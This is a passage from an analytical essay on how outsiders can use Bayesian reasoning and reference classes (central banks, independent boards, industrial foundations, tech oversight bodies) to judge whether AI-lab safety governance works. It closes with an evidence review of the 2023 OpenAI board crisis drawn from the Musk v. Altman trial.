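Better access would change this, because the 0.20 figure combines the chance that a lasting refusal happened with the chance that she would hear of it. For an auditor who could read all the board's records, the figure might be 0.60, and finding no lasting refusal would then lower a 30% belief to 15%.

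How much a test can change someone's belief also depends on where that belief starts. According to the supplementary materials to *Mixing Methods* (Humphreys and Jacobs, 2015), finding a smoking gun moves people most when their prior is roughly 0.2 to 0.4, and a failed hoop test moves them most at around 0.6 to 0.8. So sceptics of a mechanism can learn most by looking for refusals, while people who already think it works should check that its basic powers exist. Someone who gave the trust only a 1% chance of working would move to 17% on finding the refusal that took our outsider to 90%, because if working trusts are that rare, most apparent smoking guns will be false alarms.

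Fairfield and Charman prefer to measure evidence in decibels, the unit of loudness. The weight of evidence is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so combining evidence means adding weights instead of multiplying ratios. The strong charter has a weight of 2 decibels and the lasting refusal 13. They suggest treating about 30 decibels, a ratio of a thousand to one, as decisive. By that standard, the refusal is good evidence but not decisive. Weak evidence can also accumulate. Five independent straws in the wind like the one in the table, all pointing the same way, would raise a belief from 30% to 64%.

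### What if the probabilities are guesses?

Nobody measured the 0.20 or the 0.01. Physicists can often derive such figures from a theory of their instruments, but there is no comparable theory of how boards behave. Fairfield and Charman, who recommend the method, concede that numbers may disguise ambiguity with "false precision" and that giving a range instead of a number "simply relocates the arbitrariness". The method is also slow. Their analysis of a single Chilean tax reform was longer than the original article, which covered that case and three others. Zaks (2020) argues in *Updating Bayesian(s)* that the wider literature lacks clear guidelines and plays down the method's pitfalls. A reply, *Understanding Bayesianism*, is much more positive about what Bayesian reasoning can do for qualitative research.

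A range still helps show which conclusions depend on the guesses. Suppose reasonable people put the chance of finding a lasting refusal between 0.10 and 0.40 if the trust works, and between 0.005 and 0.05 if it is hollow.

| Starting belief | Belief after finding a lasting refusal | Belief after finding none |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% to 90% | 6% to 10% |
| 30% | 46% to 97% | 21% to 29% |
| 50% | 67% to 99% | 38% to 49% |

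With access this poor, failing to find a refusal is weak evidence against the trust under every combination of figures. Finding one would nearly settle the matter under only some of them, depending mostly on how often a hollow trust could produce such a record. Raising that figure from 0.01 to 0.05, with the others as in the original example, lowers the probability that the trust works from 90% to 63%. Raising the chance that a working trust produces such a record from 0.20 to 0.24 increases that probability by only about one point.

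The calculation therefore narrows a general disagreement about trusts to whether management could stage a refusal, or give way on a product it had already lost interest in. People can look for evidence on that. Fairfield and Charman see this narrowing as one of the more valuable uses of the method, more valuable than the final percentage. Anyone who accepts the ratio of 20 and still thinks the trust is probably hollow must have started out giving it less than a 5% chance of working.

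### How the reasoning goes wrong

The calculation above had only two hypotheses, which is a mistake if a third is plausible. Fairfield and Charman's Chilean case shows how much the choice of rival hypotheses matters. In 2005 Chile's right-wing opposition accepted the end of a tax subsidy that mainly benefited the rich. Fairfield's explanation was that the president had tied the subsidy to inequality during an election campaign, so the opposition would have lost votes by defending it. Informants in the governing coalition said the coalition had considered ending the subsidy several times before and given up each time because the right resisted.

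This testimony was much stronger evidence against one rival explanation than against another. Fairfield and Charman judged it a thousand times more probable under her explanation than under the theory that Chile's consensual institutions had produced the agreement, since those institutions had been there all along. They judged it only about twice as probable under her explanation as under a third theory, that the right's wealthy supporters no longer had much at stake.

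For AI labs, the rival explanation people most often leave out is that cautious managers would have taken the safer course without the mechanism. Suppose a lab delays a risky launch after its committee reviews it, and an outsider had previously given three explanations equal weight. The figures are again invented.

| | The device works | Management is cautious anyway | The device is hollow |
|---|---|---|---|
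| Starting belief | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Chance of such a delay | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Belief after the delay | 53% | 42% | 5% |
| Chance of then finding a dated plan showing that management meant to launch | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Belief after finding the plan | 81% | 11% | 8% |

If the outsider had compared only a working device with a hollow one, starting at 50% each, the delay alone would have raised her probability that the device works to 91%. When she also considers cautious management, that probability after the delay is only 53%. The launch plan helps her distinguish the two leading explanations, a working device and cautious management, although it can't help her tell a working device from a hollow one.

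When evidence comes from the party being judged, Fairfield and Charman recommend treating it as "this source stated X" and not as X itself. They imagine a president's adviser who tells a researcher that Congress passed a pension reform because the president had persuaded the public. The adviser would have every reason to say this even if the president's chief of staff had bribed the legislators.

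A lab's announcement that its trust once blocked a launch can be weighed the same way. Perhaps a company with a working trust would make such an announcement with probability 0.15, and a company with a hollow one would describe an ordinary delay as a refusal with probability 0.05. The ratio is 3, so the announcement raises a 30% belief that the trust works to 56%, whereas proof of the refusal itself raised it to 90%. If a company chooses which minutes to publish, the probability to estimate is that it would have found something this flattering to publish.

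Outsiders can then make matters worse by counting the announcement more than once. For example, the chief executive may repeat the story in an interview, and a newspaper may report it. Someone who treats these as three independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, multiplies the odds by 27 and arrives at a probability of 92%. If the interview and the article only repeat the announcement, the probability should still be 56%, because, as Bennett points out, a piece of evidence that is wholly determined by another adds nothing to it.

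The exact rule is that a researcher must estimate the probability of each new piece given both the hypothesis and the evidence already counted:

$$P(E_1 E_2\mid W)=P(E_1\mid W)\times P(E_2\mid E_1, W)$$

Fairfield and Charman treated statements from a Chilean finance ministry official and the former president as one piece of evidence, because the two had surely discussed the reform with each other. If former colleagues at a lab give reporters the same account of a board meeting, their statements may also need to be counted as one piece of evidence.

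People can also easily pick the probabilities after seeing the result. An admirer who reads that a committee delayed a minor product may decide that a hollow committee would almost never have done so, while a critic decides that management would have lost nothing by agreeing. Both can then produce a calculation that confirms what they already believed. As a partial check, Bennett suggests running the calculation backwards. Someone who moves from 40% to 95% on one piece of evidence must think that evidence just over 28 times more probable if the explanation is true than if it is false. If that sounds absurd when stated aloud, they have raised their confidence too much.

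### Writing expectations down in advance

The more reliable remedy is to write down expectations before the evidence arrives. Before a lab's next major launch, an outsider could publish a dated list of the rival explanations, the evidence each should leave, where she will look for it, and a range of probabilities for each. She should also say what would count against the explanation she favours. If she lists only signs of success, she could explain away every failure later.

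Under Bayes' rule, the order in which a person takes in evidence makes no difference to the correct answer. A researcher can form a theory from one part of a case and test it on another, as a doctor confirms an unexpected diagnosis with a further test on the same patient. But this assumes the researcher judges the probabilities the same way whether or not she knows the result. Most people find that hard, especially when they have already praised or condemned the company in public.

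The outsider's expectations will sometimes be wrong for good reasons, and she will want to revise her explanation. According to TASO's *Process tracing briefing* for evaluators, the bigger the revision, the more important it is to derive and test new implications. For instance, she might expect a committee to object in writing, then learn that it objects only by telephone. She can keep her explanation by supposing that the committee does its work in calls, but she should then say what evidence the calls would leave, such as calendar entries or engineers changing their plans the same afternoon.

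If outsiders publish the list of evidence they will look for, the lab can read it and change its behavior to match. For example, if they announce that they will count committee meetings, the committee may simply meet more often. The best items are ones that a company could hardly produce unless the mechanism were working, such as a launch date that moved against management's recorded wishes.

### Did it help, and under what conditions?

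Process tracing can show how a cause produced an effect in one case. But the method cannot estimate an intervention's net effect, according to *Process tracing with Bayesian updating*, from the International Institute for Environment and Development. For example, an outsider might establish that a committee forced a delay but not learn how much the delay improved safety.

Contribution analysis, which the Canadian evaluator John Mayne developed around 2000, is a method for judging whether a programme made a real contribution to an outcome when, as is usual, the outcome has several causes. The evaluator sets out the programme's theory of change, the chain of steps that should lead to the result, along with the assumptions behind each step. She gathers evidence on every step, considers what else could explain the outcome, and writes a provisional account. She then collects more evidence where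 the account is weakest and revises it.

For a safety committee, the chain might be: testers find a danger and report it in time, the committee understands the report and demands a safeguard, engineers build the safeguard, and the safeguard holds up when outsiders attack it. Evidence on labs tends to concern the committee's demand, because charters and testimony describe that step. An evaluator using contribution analysis would also look at the other links, including the last one, which determines whether the condition of effect is met.

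The weakness of this approach is that it starts from the programme's own account of how it works. A company's account of how its trust protects the public is a theory of change written by an interested party. An evaluator who checks only the steps in that theory may confirm that the trustees met and the directors listened, but miss that cautious founders made the decisions. She has to trace rival explanations as thoroughly as the official one.

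Realist evaluation, which Ray Pawson and Nick Tilley set out in *Realistic Evaluation* (1997), asks what works, for whom and in what circumstances, rather than just whether something works. In one of their examples, security cameras in a car park cannot physically stop a thief, but they may help guards catch him if guards are nearby, or reassure drivers, so that more people use the car park and thieves have less privacy. Pawson and Tilley call these ways of changing people's behaviour "mechanisms" and expect each one to operate only in some contexts, so a realist evaluation reports the context and mechanism along with the outcome.

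For a trust that elects directors, this approach would give several narrower claims to test. Fear of removal may restrain directors who value their seats but not those who plan to leave. A committee's request for a delay may hold when the lab is well ahead of its rivals but fail in the week a competitor launches. Such claims let researchers make several comparisons using one mechanism, because the same committee faces different conditions from one launch to the next.

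Some of the most important conditions are hidden, especially what executives want. *Process Tracing with Causal Models*, a textbook chapter, discusses a similar problem in the study of corruption. Transparency rules may restrain politicians who care about long-term influence over policy, but not those who only want to get rich quickly. Researchers cannot observe these motives directly, but they can look for signs of them, such as whether a politician regularly makes decisions with broad, long-run benefits. Such decisions are evidence of whether the rules could reduce corruption, even though they play no part in how the rules work.

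At a lab, one such symptom might be how executives treat safety work that no committee can demand and no outsider will see. If they cut it whenever money is tight, the committee will probably have to overcome resistance in hard cases. The committee will have an easier time if executives protect that work, but it will also be harder for an outsider to show that the committee made the difference.

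## What do similar bodies in other fields lead us to expect?

To apply Bayes' rule, we need a starting belief about whether a governance mechanism works, but a unique mechanism has no track record on which to base one. Forecasters in this position usually turn to a reference class, a group of similar cases with known outcomes. For example, an insurer bases a new driver's premium on the accidents of other drivers of the same age, then adjusts it once the driver has a record.

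But the driver also belongs to other groups, such as people who own the same car or live in the same town, and each group has its own accident rate. Anthropic's trust belongs to several groups too. Like an independent central bank, it is supposed to resist people who would gain from a short-sighted decision. The directors it picks resemble the independent directors of any large company. It also has something in common with the foundations that control some Danish companies and with the councils technology companies have set up to oversee themselves.

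Suppose one of these classes suggests a 50% chance that the trust works and another suggests 10%. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 would raise the first figure to 75% and the second to 25%. Two people could then agree about every document and still disagree about whether the trust works, because one compared it to the German central bank and the other compared it to a failed ethics council.

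### Central banks

Governments are often tempted to create money freely before an election, which causes inflation later. Many have therefore passed laws giving control of monetary policy to a central bank that ministers cannot easily overrule. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, recommends similar protections for safety teams at AI labs. He points to the US Federal Reserve, which has its own income and whose leaders serve staggered 14-year terms and can be removed only for cause. At OpenAI, by contrast, the members of the internal Safety Advisory Group were at the time appointed by the company's leadership and rotated every year, and the published framework gave them no protection from removal.

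Economists have studied for decades whether such protections work. They have an advantage over anyone studying AI labs because they can tell from published inflation figures how well the protected body did its job.

Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992), in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, compared up to 72 countries between 1950 and 1989. They first scored 16 features of the central banks' charters from 0 to 1, deliberately ignoring how countries applied them. A charter scored 1 on the governor's term if it was longer than eight years, and 0 on dismissal if the government could dismiss the governor unconditionally. Other features covered who decides monetary policy, the bank's stated objectives, and limits on its lending to the government. A weighted average gave each country an index of legal independence for each decade. In the 1980s, West Germany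 scored highest, at 0.69, and Poland lowest, at 0.10. Median legal independence was similar in industrial and developing countries, at 0.33 and 0.34.

The charters could mislead, however. The governor of Argentina's central bank had a legal term of four years, but by tradition offered to resign whenever the government or even the finance minister changed. Governors there lasted about a year on average. So Cukierman and colleagues also counted how often each country changed its governor. No industrial country averaged more than one change every five years, while more than half of the developing countries did.

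They then related both measures to inflation. A few countries had inflation in three digits, which would have swamped the rest, so they used

$$D=\frac{\pi}{1+\pi}$$

where $\pi$ is the inflation rate. Inflation of 100% thus counts as 0.5. The law predicted inflation in one group of countries and the turnover of governors predicted it in the other.

| Change in $D$ when the measure rises by 1 | Industrial countries | Developing countries |
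|---|---|---|
| Index of legal independence | −0.06 | 0.01, not significant |
| Changes of governor per year | −0.08, an effect that disappears without Iceland | 0.28 |

Among industrial countries, raising a central bank's legal independence from Norway's level in the 1980s (0.17 on the index) to West Germany's would be associated with a fall in inflation from Norway's 8% to about 4.5%. In developing countries, legal independence made no visible difference to inflation, but replacing the central bank's governor every two years instead of every five would be associated with a rise in inflation from, say, 11% to 22%.

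An outsider studying a lab therefore needs separate scores for what the charter provides and for what people do. A score for conduct could start with how often members of a trust or committee leave, and whether they leave after disputes. Low turnover would be weak evidence of independence, though, because a compliant central bank governor may also keep the job for years. Iceland changed its governor less often than any other industrial country but had the highest inflation among them. For this reason Cukierman and colleagues also sent specialists a questionnaire, and got usable answers for 23 countries. It asked, among other things, whether any conflict between the bank and the government had clearly ended in the bank's favor. The charter scores, turnover rates and questionnaire answers hardly correlated with one another.

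They also found that, in industrial countries, limits on central bank lending to the government accounted for the legal index's relation to inflation. Rules about the governor's job, who makes policy and the bank's objectives added nothing significant. If AI labs are similar, a charter rule against a specific act, such as releasing a model that has failed a given test, deserves more confidence than a statement of purpose or a right to choose directors.

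This evidence doesn't prove that independence lowers inflation. High inflation can also cause a central bank to lose its independence, because the public blames the bank and ministers find it easier to interfere. In the 1992 data, high turnover in one decade predicted inflation in the next, but high inflation also predicted turnover.

Posen (1995), in *Declarations Are Not Enough*, argued that central banks are independent where the financial sector opposes inflation and has the political means to defend the central bank. He built an index of this opposition from features such as whether a country is federal and whether its banks may combine several lines of business. Across 17 industrialized countries, the index predicted both legal independence and low inflation. Once he controlled for it, legal independence no longer predicted inflation. A trust at an AI lab might likewise work only where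 employees, customers or officials would defend it, and those people might make the company careful even without a trust.

Later research found more evidence that central bank independence laws work. Klomp and de Haan (2010), in *Inflation and Central Bank Independence*, analyzed 59 studies and found significant publication bias (journals' tendency to print some results more readily than others), but also a genuine effect of independence on inflation. Jung, Romelli and Farvaque, in *Do central bank reforms lead to more monetary discipline*, used data on 155 countries up to 2023. To separate cause from effect, they used the pressure on governments to follow reforms in neighboring countries. Legal reforms reduced excessive money growth in democracies over about ten years, but had no significant effect in autocracies.

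The later evidence is weaker for the turnover of governors, which had looked informative in 1992. Jung and colleagues found no significant relation between turnover and money growth. *Inflation in Developing Countries* (2001) had already reported that the link between turnover and inflation often disappeared after controlling for other variables, and otherwise depended on the countries with high inflation. So conduct matters, but a single convenient measure of it may not capture much.

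Independence can also be temporary. Jung and colleagues describe a "seesaw effect", in which a government that has granted its central bank independence tries to win back control by choosing compliant governors. In their data, 76 countries reduced their central bank's legal independence at some point, 15 of them by a large amount.

### Independent directors

Anthropic's trust acts through the directors it elects, so it matters whether independent directors change what companies do. An independent director neither works for the company nor has significant business ties to it. *The Non-Correlation between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance* (Bhagat and Black, 1998) studied 934 of the largest American companies over about a decade. Unprofitable companies tended to add independent directors, but the study found no evidence that this helped, and companies with more independent boards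 performed no better than others. Enron, which collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud, had eleven independent directors on a board of fourteen.

Profit is a poor measure of a device meant to restrain the pursuit of profit. A survey of the field, Hermalin and Weisbach's *Boards of Directors as an Endogenously Determined Institution* (2003), offers a more useful way to read these results. It treats the effect of a board as two steps. A characteristic of the board, $c$, influences its actions, $a$, and those actions influence the company's performance, $p$:

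$$a=\varphi c+\varepsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad p=\beta a+\eta$$

Here $\varepsilon$ and $\eta$ stand for everything else that affects actions and performance. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

$$p=\beta\varphi c+\beta\varepsilon+\eta$$

A study that compares boards directly with performance estimates the product $\beta\varphi$, with noise from both steps. If $\varphi$ and $\beta$ were each 0.3, the product would be only 0.09. A few board meetings a year could easily matter without having a detectable effect on profits.

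Studies that looked only at whether boards change decisions found clearer results. Boards dominated by outsiders responded more to poor performance when deciding whether to replace the chief executive. When companies announced acquisitions, their share prices fell by an average of 1.86% if independent directors were a minority of the board and by 0.07% if they made up at least half. At an AI lab, too, evidence that a governance mechanism changes decisions is likely to appear long before evidence that it reduces risk.

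Companies choose their own boards, so these studies face the same selection problem as a comparison of labs with and without trusts. In Hermalin and Weisbach's model, the chief executive and the board bargain over how independent the board will be. A chief executive who has done exceptionally well is hard to replace and can obtain a less independent board, while poor results give the directors more bargaining power. Studies support the model's predictions that companies add independent directors after bad years and that independence declines over a chief executive's tenure. Companies already in trouble therefore tend to have more independent boards, which makes such boards look less effective than they are.

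Selection can also make independent boards look more effective than they are, since Hermalin and Weisbach suspect that directors who already want to stand up to management set up their boards to do so. Their bargaining model implies that a run of successful products would make an AI lab's chief executive harder to oppose, while also raising the amount of money at stake in the next release.

A legal mandate takes some of the choice about governance away from companies. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, new rules required listed American companies to have independent boards. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Were Non-Independent Boards Really Captured Before Sarbanes-Oxley?* (2017) describes a way to use this change. Some companies had to replace directors to comply, while others kept the same people because directors who had counted as non-independent met the new definition. Comparing the two groups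 can separate the effect of new directors from the effect of new labels. The article describes clean evidence on the mandates as limited and contested. The distinction still matters when an AI lab announces that its board has become more independent, because the number of independent directors can rise without anyone new joining the board.

### Companies owned by foundations

Most independent directors still answer to shareholders who want profits, but some companies, mainly in northern Europe, have a controlling owner with no personal profit motive. This owner is an industrial foundation, a nonprofit that owns a business and usually aims above all to preserve it. Thomsen and Kavadis, in *Enterprise Foundations*, name Carlsberg, Bosch, Rolex and Ikea among the companies that foundations ultimately own.

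*Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared 394 foundation-owned Danish companies with about 50,000 others between 2003 and 2012. The foundation-owned companies averaged 817 employees, against 38 for companies in general. The paper therefore adjusted for size, industry and profitability, and repeated the comparison with only large companies and then only family-owned ones as the comparison group.

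Foundations were steady owners. Their companies relied less on debt than otherwise similar companies, with equity, the owners' own money, making up 11 percentage points more of their assets. Managers left less often overall but were more likely to leave after a year of losses, which suggests that patient owners can still respond to poor results. Foundation ownership had a much smaller effect on everyday business decisions, adding about 0.01 to an index of long-term behavior that runs from 0 to 1. Among large companies, the foundation-owned ones scored lower on the investment part of the index.

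More strikingly, a foundation-owned company had about a 30% chance of lasting beyond 40 years, compared with 10% for other companies. Some of this gap is misleading, because a founder typically hands a company to a foundation decades after starting it, and companies that failed young never got that far. But the gap persists among companies that reached age 30. By age 60, about 30% of the foundation-owned ones had disappeared, compared with 80% of the others. "Disappeared" includes takeovers as well as bankruptcies.

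Thomsen and colleagues cite earlier studies, several of them by Thomsen, as showing that foundation-owned companies compete successfully with other companies, but they did not test returns themselves. The cited findings are useful evidence against the view that a company must decline if nobody at the top stands to get rich. They are weaker evidence that foundation ownership causes the good results, because founders may choose it for companies that already take a long view.

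This evidence may apply only partly to a trust that elects directors but has no economic stake. Such a trust shares the foundation's lack of a personal profit motive, and perhaps its patience, but not its wealth. A foundation that owns most of a company can accept lower dividends for years, and Thomsen and colleagues think the form suits companies that can finance much of their growth themselves. The leading AI labs raise enormous sums from outside investors, and a trust with no money of its own cannot replace them. The OpenAI Foundation is a closer match because it owns part of its company, but OpenAI also needs outside capital.

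The two kinds of body also have different goals. An industrial foundation succeeds if its company survives, whereas a safety body may have to risk the company's position. A safety body that put the lab's survival first might push for an early release to avoid falling behind. A company's long survival is therefore evidence that control without a profit motive can last, which is one of the five conditions, but it is little evidence of whether the controllers would protect the public.

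### Oversight bodies at technology companies

Technology companies have tried to create such bodies themselves, and the best-known attempts had very different powers.

In March 2019 Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight outsiders. They were to meet four times that year and discuss questions such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. The council could advise Google but not block a product. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigrants. Another member resigned. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it, before its first meeting.

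DeepMind, the London AI lab that Google bought in 2014, spent years negotiating for more legal independence from its owner. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that DeepMind's founders had sought a structure like a nonprofit's, arguing that a single company should not control very powerful AI, and that Google had recently ended the talks. The structure was never set up, so it made no decisions. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group.

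Meta's Oversight Board began taking cases in 2020, funded by $130 million that the company had placed in an irrevocable trust. Its rulings on whether particular posts should stay up bind the company unless obeying them would break the law. Meta must respond to the board's recommendations on general policy but doesn't have to follow them. In May 2021 the board upheld the suspension of Donald Trump's accounts but objected to its indefinite length, and the company then set a term of two years. In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking program and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The board later criticized the company for announcing these changes hastily, but it had no power to stop them.

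Meta's board is evidence that a company can set up a body and publicly obey it, at least on single posts. Its binding authority does not cover decisions that shape the whole business. Google's council had no binding authority, so its collapse is weak evidence of how a body with legal powers would fare, but it shows how quickly a company can drop an advisory body that has become an embarrassment. The DeepMind talks are evidence about an earlier stage, when a parent company decides how much control to give away.

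With so few cases, the estimate depends heavily on how one counts them. Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating a chance from a short record when nothing else is known, puts the probability of success next time at

$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

after $s$ successes in $n$ trials. If none of the three attempts counts as a success, because none ever controlled a major commercial decision, the estimate is 20%. If Meta's binding rulings count, it is 40%. Leaving out DeepMind, where there was no body to test, changes these figures to 25% and 50%. The cases are not a random sample either, since failures as public as Google's are easy to remember.

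### Choosing a starting belief

No study has measured how often bodies like these prevail in hard cases, so the figures below are rough judgements of how likely each kind of body is to bring about a more far-sighted decision when immediate incentives discourage it.

| Reference class | Starting belief | How an AI lab differs |
|---|---|---|
| Central banks with legal independence in democracies | 50–70% | A central bank carries out monetary policy itself, while a trust or committee oversees people who know more than it does |
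| Central banks whose governors the government replaces often | 10–20% | Some labs protect members better than this |
| Independent directors | 20–40% | A fast-growing lab's chief executive may be unusually hard to oppose |
| Industrial foundations | 40–60% | A lab needs far more outside capital, and its survival is not the same as public safety |
| Technology companies' own oversight bodies | 10–25% | Some labs' devices have stronger legal powers than any of the three examples |

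When comparing a lab's safety body with bodies elsewhere, who can dissolve it and who would defend it matter more than the industry and investors that labs share with technology companies. A safety council that management can dissolve by itself is most like Google's, however distinguished its members. A committee with a binding right to stop a release, under terms that a state attorney general can enforce, is somewhat closer to a central bank.

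We should not expect a lab's safety committee to be as likely to succeed as an independent central bank. If Posen is right, independent central banks owe much of their success to a rich and well-organized group that loses money when the banks give in to pressure. The people whom a dangerous AI model would harm are mostly strangers to one another, and many would not know they were at risk. They also have no monthly figure like the inflation rate from which they could tell that the committee had given in.

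For a body with real legal powers at a lab that depends on outside capital, a starting probability of 15% to 40% that it works seems reasonable. The estimate should be near the top of that range for people who expect courts and officials to enforce the terms, and near the bottom for those who expect investors and a popular chief executive to prevail. Starting at 70% requires a reason to expect a lab's trust to do as well as the central bank of a stable democracy, while anyone starting at 2% has to explain why Meta obeyed its Oversight Board over Trump's suspension and why Danish foundations have kept control of their companies for so long.

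## What did the OpenAI board crisis of 2023 test?

OpenAI's nonprofit board fired the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. Within a week he was back, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him were leaving the board. Some people conclude that such boards are powerless, and others that they can wreck a company. A lawsuit has since made sworn testimony and private messages public, so outsiders can check these conclusions against evidence they rarely get about a board's decisions.

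### The dismissal and its reversal

In 2023 OpenAI was a charity that controlled several for-profit companies. The charity's directors chose their own successors, and investors had no vote. Investors had also agreed to cap their profits at up to 100 times their investment. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 article in the Harvard Law Review, notes that OpenAI advised investors to view any investment "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft, which invested $10 billion that year and supplied computing power, had accepted these terms.

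The board had six members. Altman, Greg Brockman (the company's president) and Ilya Sutskever (its chief scientist) worked at OpenAI. Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner were independent and held no equity. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that the three independents and Sutskever signed a document on 16 November that ended Altman's employment and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. The next day, OpenAI (2023) announced that the board had removed Altman because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered its ability to do its job. The announcement gave no examples. The board also removed Brockman as chairman.

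Employees and investors objected over the weekend. By Sunday night the directors had chosen a second interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, from outside the company. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered to hire every OpenAI employee to work under Altman. More than 750 employees, over 90% of the staff according to OODA Loop, signed a letter threatening to accept. Murati signed first, and Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, also signed.

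Many of the signers also had money at stake. The venture firm Thrive Capital was arranging for investors to buy shares from existing holders, in a tender offer that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Employees who had expected to sell could lose that chance if the company collapsed.

On 21 November the board agreed to take Altman back. Fortune (2023) reported that two new directors would join: Bret Taylor, a former chair of Twitter's board, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury Secretary. D'Angelo was the only director certain to stay. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats. Altman regained his board seat in March 2024, after an outside review.

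### Three explanations

One explanation is that the board had enough power but used it clumsily. Another is that the board had a real right to fire Altman, but no dismissal could have survived the opposition of people the company depended on. Other observers say the quarrel was about trust and candor, so it didn't test safety oversight at all. The evidence should differ depending on which explanation is right.

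| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Bad execution | Poor preparation, and insiders who shared the board's concerns but would not back the dismissal | Signs that staff and Microsoft would have fought a well-explained dismissal just as hard |
| Fragile power | People with no vote on the board setting the terms of the settlement, and somewhere for the staff to go | Directors backing down before anyone threatened the company |
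| No test of safety oversight | Board papers about honesty and management, with no launch that directors wanted to stop | Records of directors acting to slow or stop a product |

The board's poor execution and its fragile power are competing explanations for why the dismissal failed. The claim about safety oversight concerns what the directors were fighting over, so it could be true under either explanation.

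Most of the new evidence comes from the lawsuit Musk v. Altman. Elon Musk, who had helped fund the charity, accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning its mission in order to enrich insiders. After three weeks of testimony in the spring of 2026, a nine-person jury took two hours to find that he had sued too late. The jury was advisory, but the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed his claims (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The jury did not rule on the merits (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, though the judge said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding (Fortune, 2026).

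The verdict therefore does not settle any questions about the dismissal, but the trial's exhibits and testimony are useful evidence. Musk owned a rival lab, xAI, and wanted the court to remove Altman, so his lawyers looked for evidence that made Altman look dishonest. OpenAI's lawyers looked for evidence that the old board was incompetent. Outsiders can learn a good deal about Altman's honesty and the board's competence from this evidence, but less about questions that neither side had a reason to ask.

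### Was safety at issue?

OpenAI's own account is based on a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published, the firm found that the board removed Altman because of a loss of trust between him and the directors. The decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security", the firm found, or from the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require them to remove him.

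Taylor and Summers, who chose the firm that conducted the review (OpenAI, 2023) and received its findings, had a stake in the outcome because they had joined the board in the settlement that brought Altman back. OpenAI published only a summary of the report. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that this troubled her more than anything else because she believed the firm had not told the public what really happened. She had her own ties to the case, since Musk's lawyers represented her, according to live notes from the trial by Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026).

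Suppose a committee in that position would publish the sentence about product safety with probability 0.9 if safety had played no part in the dismissal, and with probability 0.4 if it had played some part. These figures are guesses, but they give a likelihood ratio of 2.25, which would raise a 50% belief that safety played no part to only 69%. The review's finding that the old board's announcement "accurately recounted" its reasons deserves more weight, because it implies that the directors really did think Altman had misled them, and the new board had little to gain from publishing that.

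Toner and McCauley defended the dismissal in The Economist in 2024. Taylor and Summers replied that the review had rejected the idea that any safety concern made the dismissal necessary. Marcus, in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, objected that the old board had complained about candor and had never claimed an immediate safety concern.

The two subjects overlap, however, because some of the alleged dishonesty was about safety procedures. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reports her testimony that Altman falsely told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through OpenAI's deployment safety board, an internal body that reviewed launches. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the deployment of GPT-4 in India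 among the red flags that led to Altman's dismissal. Altman denied deceiving anyone, telling the court, "I was not trying to deceive the board," as California Insider reported.

The testimony about the safety board is weaker than it looks. Sutskever had made a similar charge, about the model GPT-4 Turbo, in a 52-page memo to the independent directors. In a deposition in October 2025, he said that Murati had told him about it, that he had not checked it with the company's lawyer, and that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review. His memo and her testimony should therefore count as one piece of evidence. Murati described her concerns as "completely management related".

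Toner testified that a "pattern of behavior", rather than any single act, led to the dismissal, according to notes by Robertson and colleagues. Nothing in the published record shows the directors trying to stop or delay a model that week. They may still have thought they were protecting safety, since a board that cannot believe its chief executive's reports cannot oversee the safety of anything he runs. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified along these lines that a board should not tolerate a chief executive who released a model without a safety review, even if the model turned out to be safe (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour, and he was answering a question that assumed the facts Musk's lawyer hoped to prove.

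Sam Altman's dismissal tested whether the directors could make him be honest with them, which safety oversight depends on. The evidence therefore supports only a narrow version of the claim that nobody tested safety oversight, namely that the crisis did not test whether the directors could hold back a product.

### Why did the dismissal fail?

Both camps have given strong evidence that the board handled the dismissal badly. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted in a hurry, without warning important stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or letting Altman respond, and that they had not expected to destabilize the company. OpenAI's new board had a reason to publicize those findings, but Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, agreed that the process was rushed and blamed the directors' inexperience. In his memo he had named people the board might talk to, but he did not know whether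 anyone had contacted them.

The directors also failed to secure the support of Murati, their chosen replacement for Altman. She had supplied many of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo and had written down complaints about Altman's management as early as September 2022. Yet according to Toner, Murati would not serve as interim chief executive unless the board found a way to "legitimize" its decision. Toner thought Murati's own support would have done that, and testified that Murati was watching for a change in the wind and "didn't realize that she was the wind". If Murati had told the staff what she had told the directors, the letter might have had fewer signatures. Toner's account moves some of the blame from the board to Murati, so Toner had an interest in giving it. Murati testified that she wanted Altman back because the board's process could not be trusted and OpenAI was "at catastrophic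 risk of falling apart".

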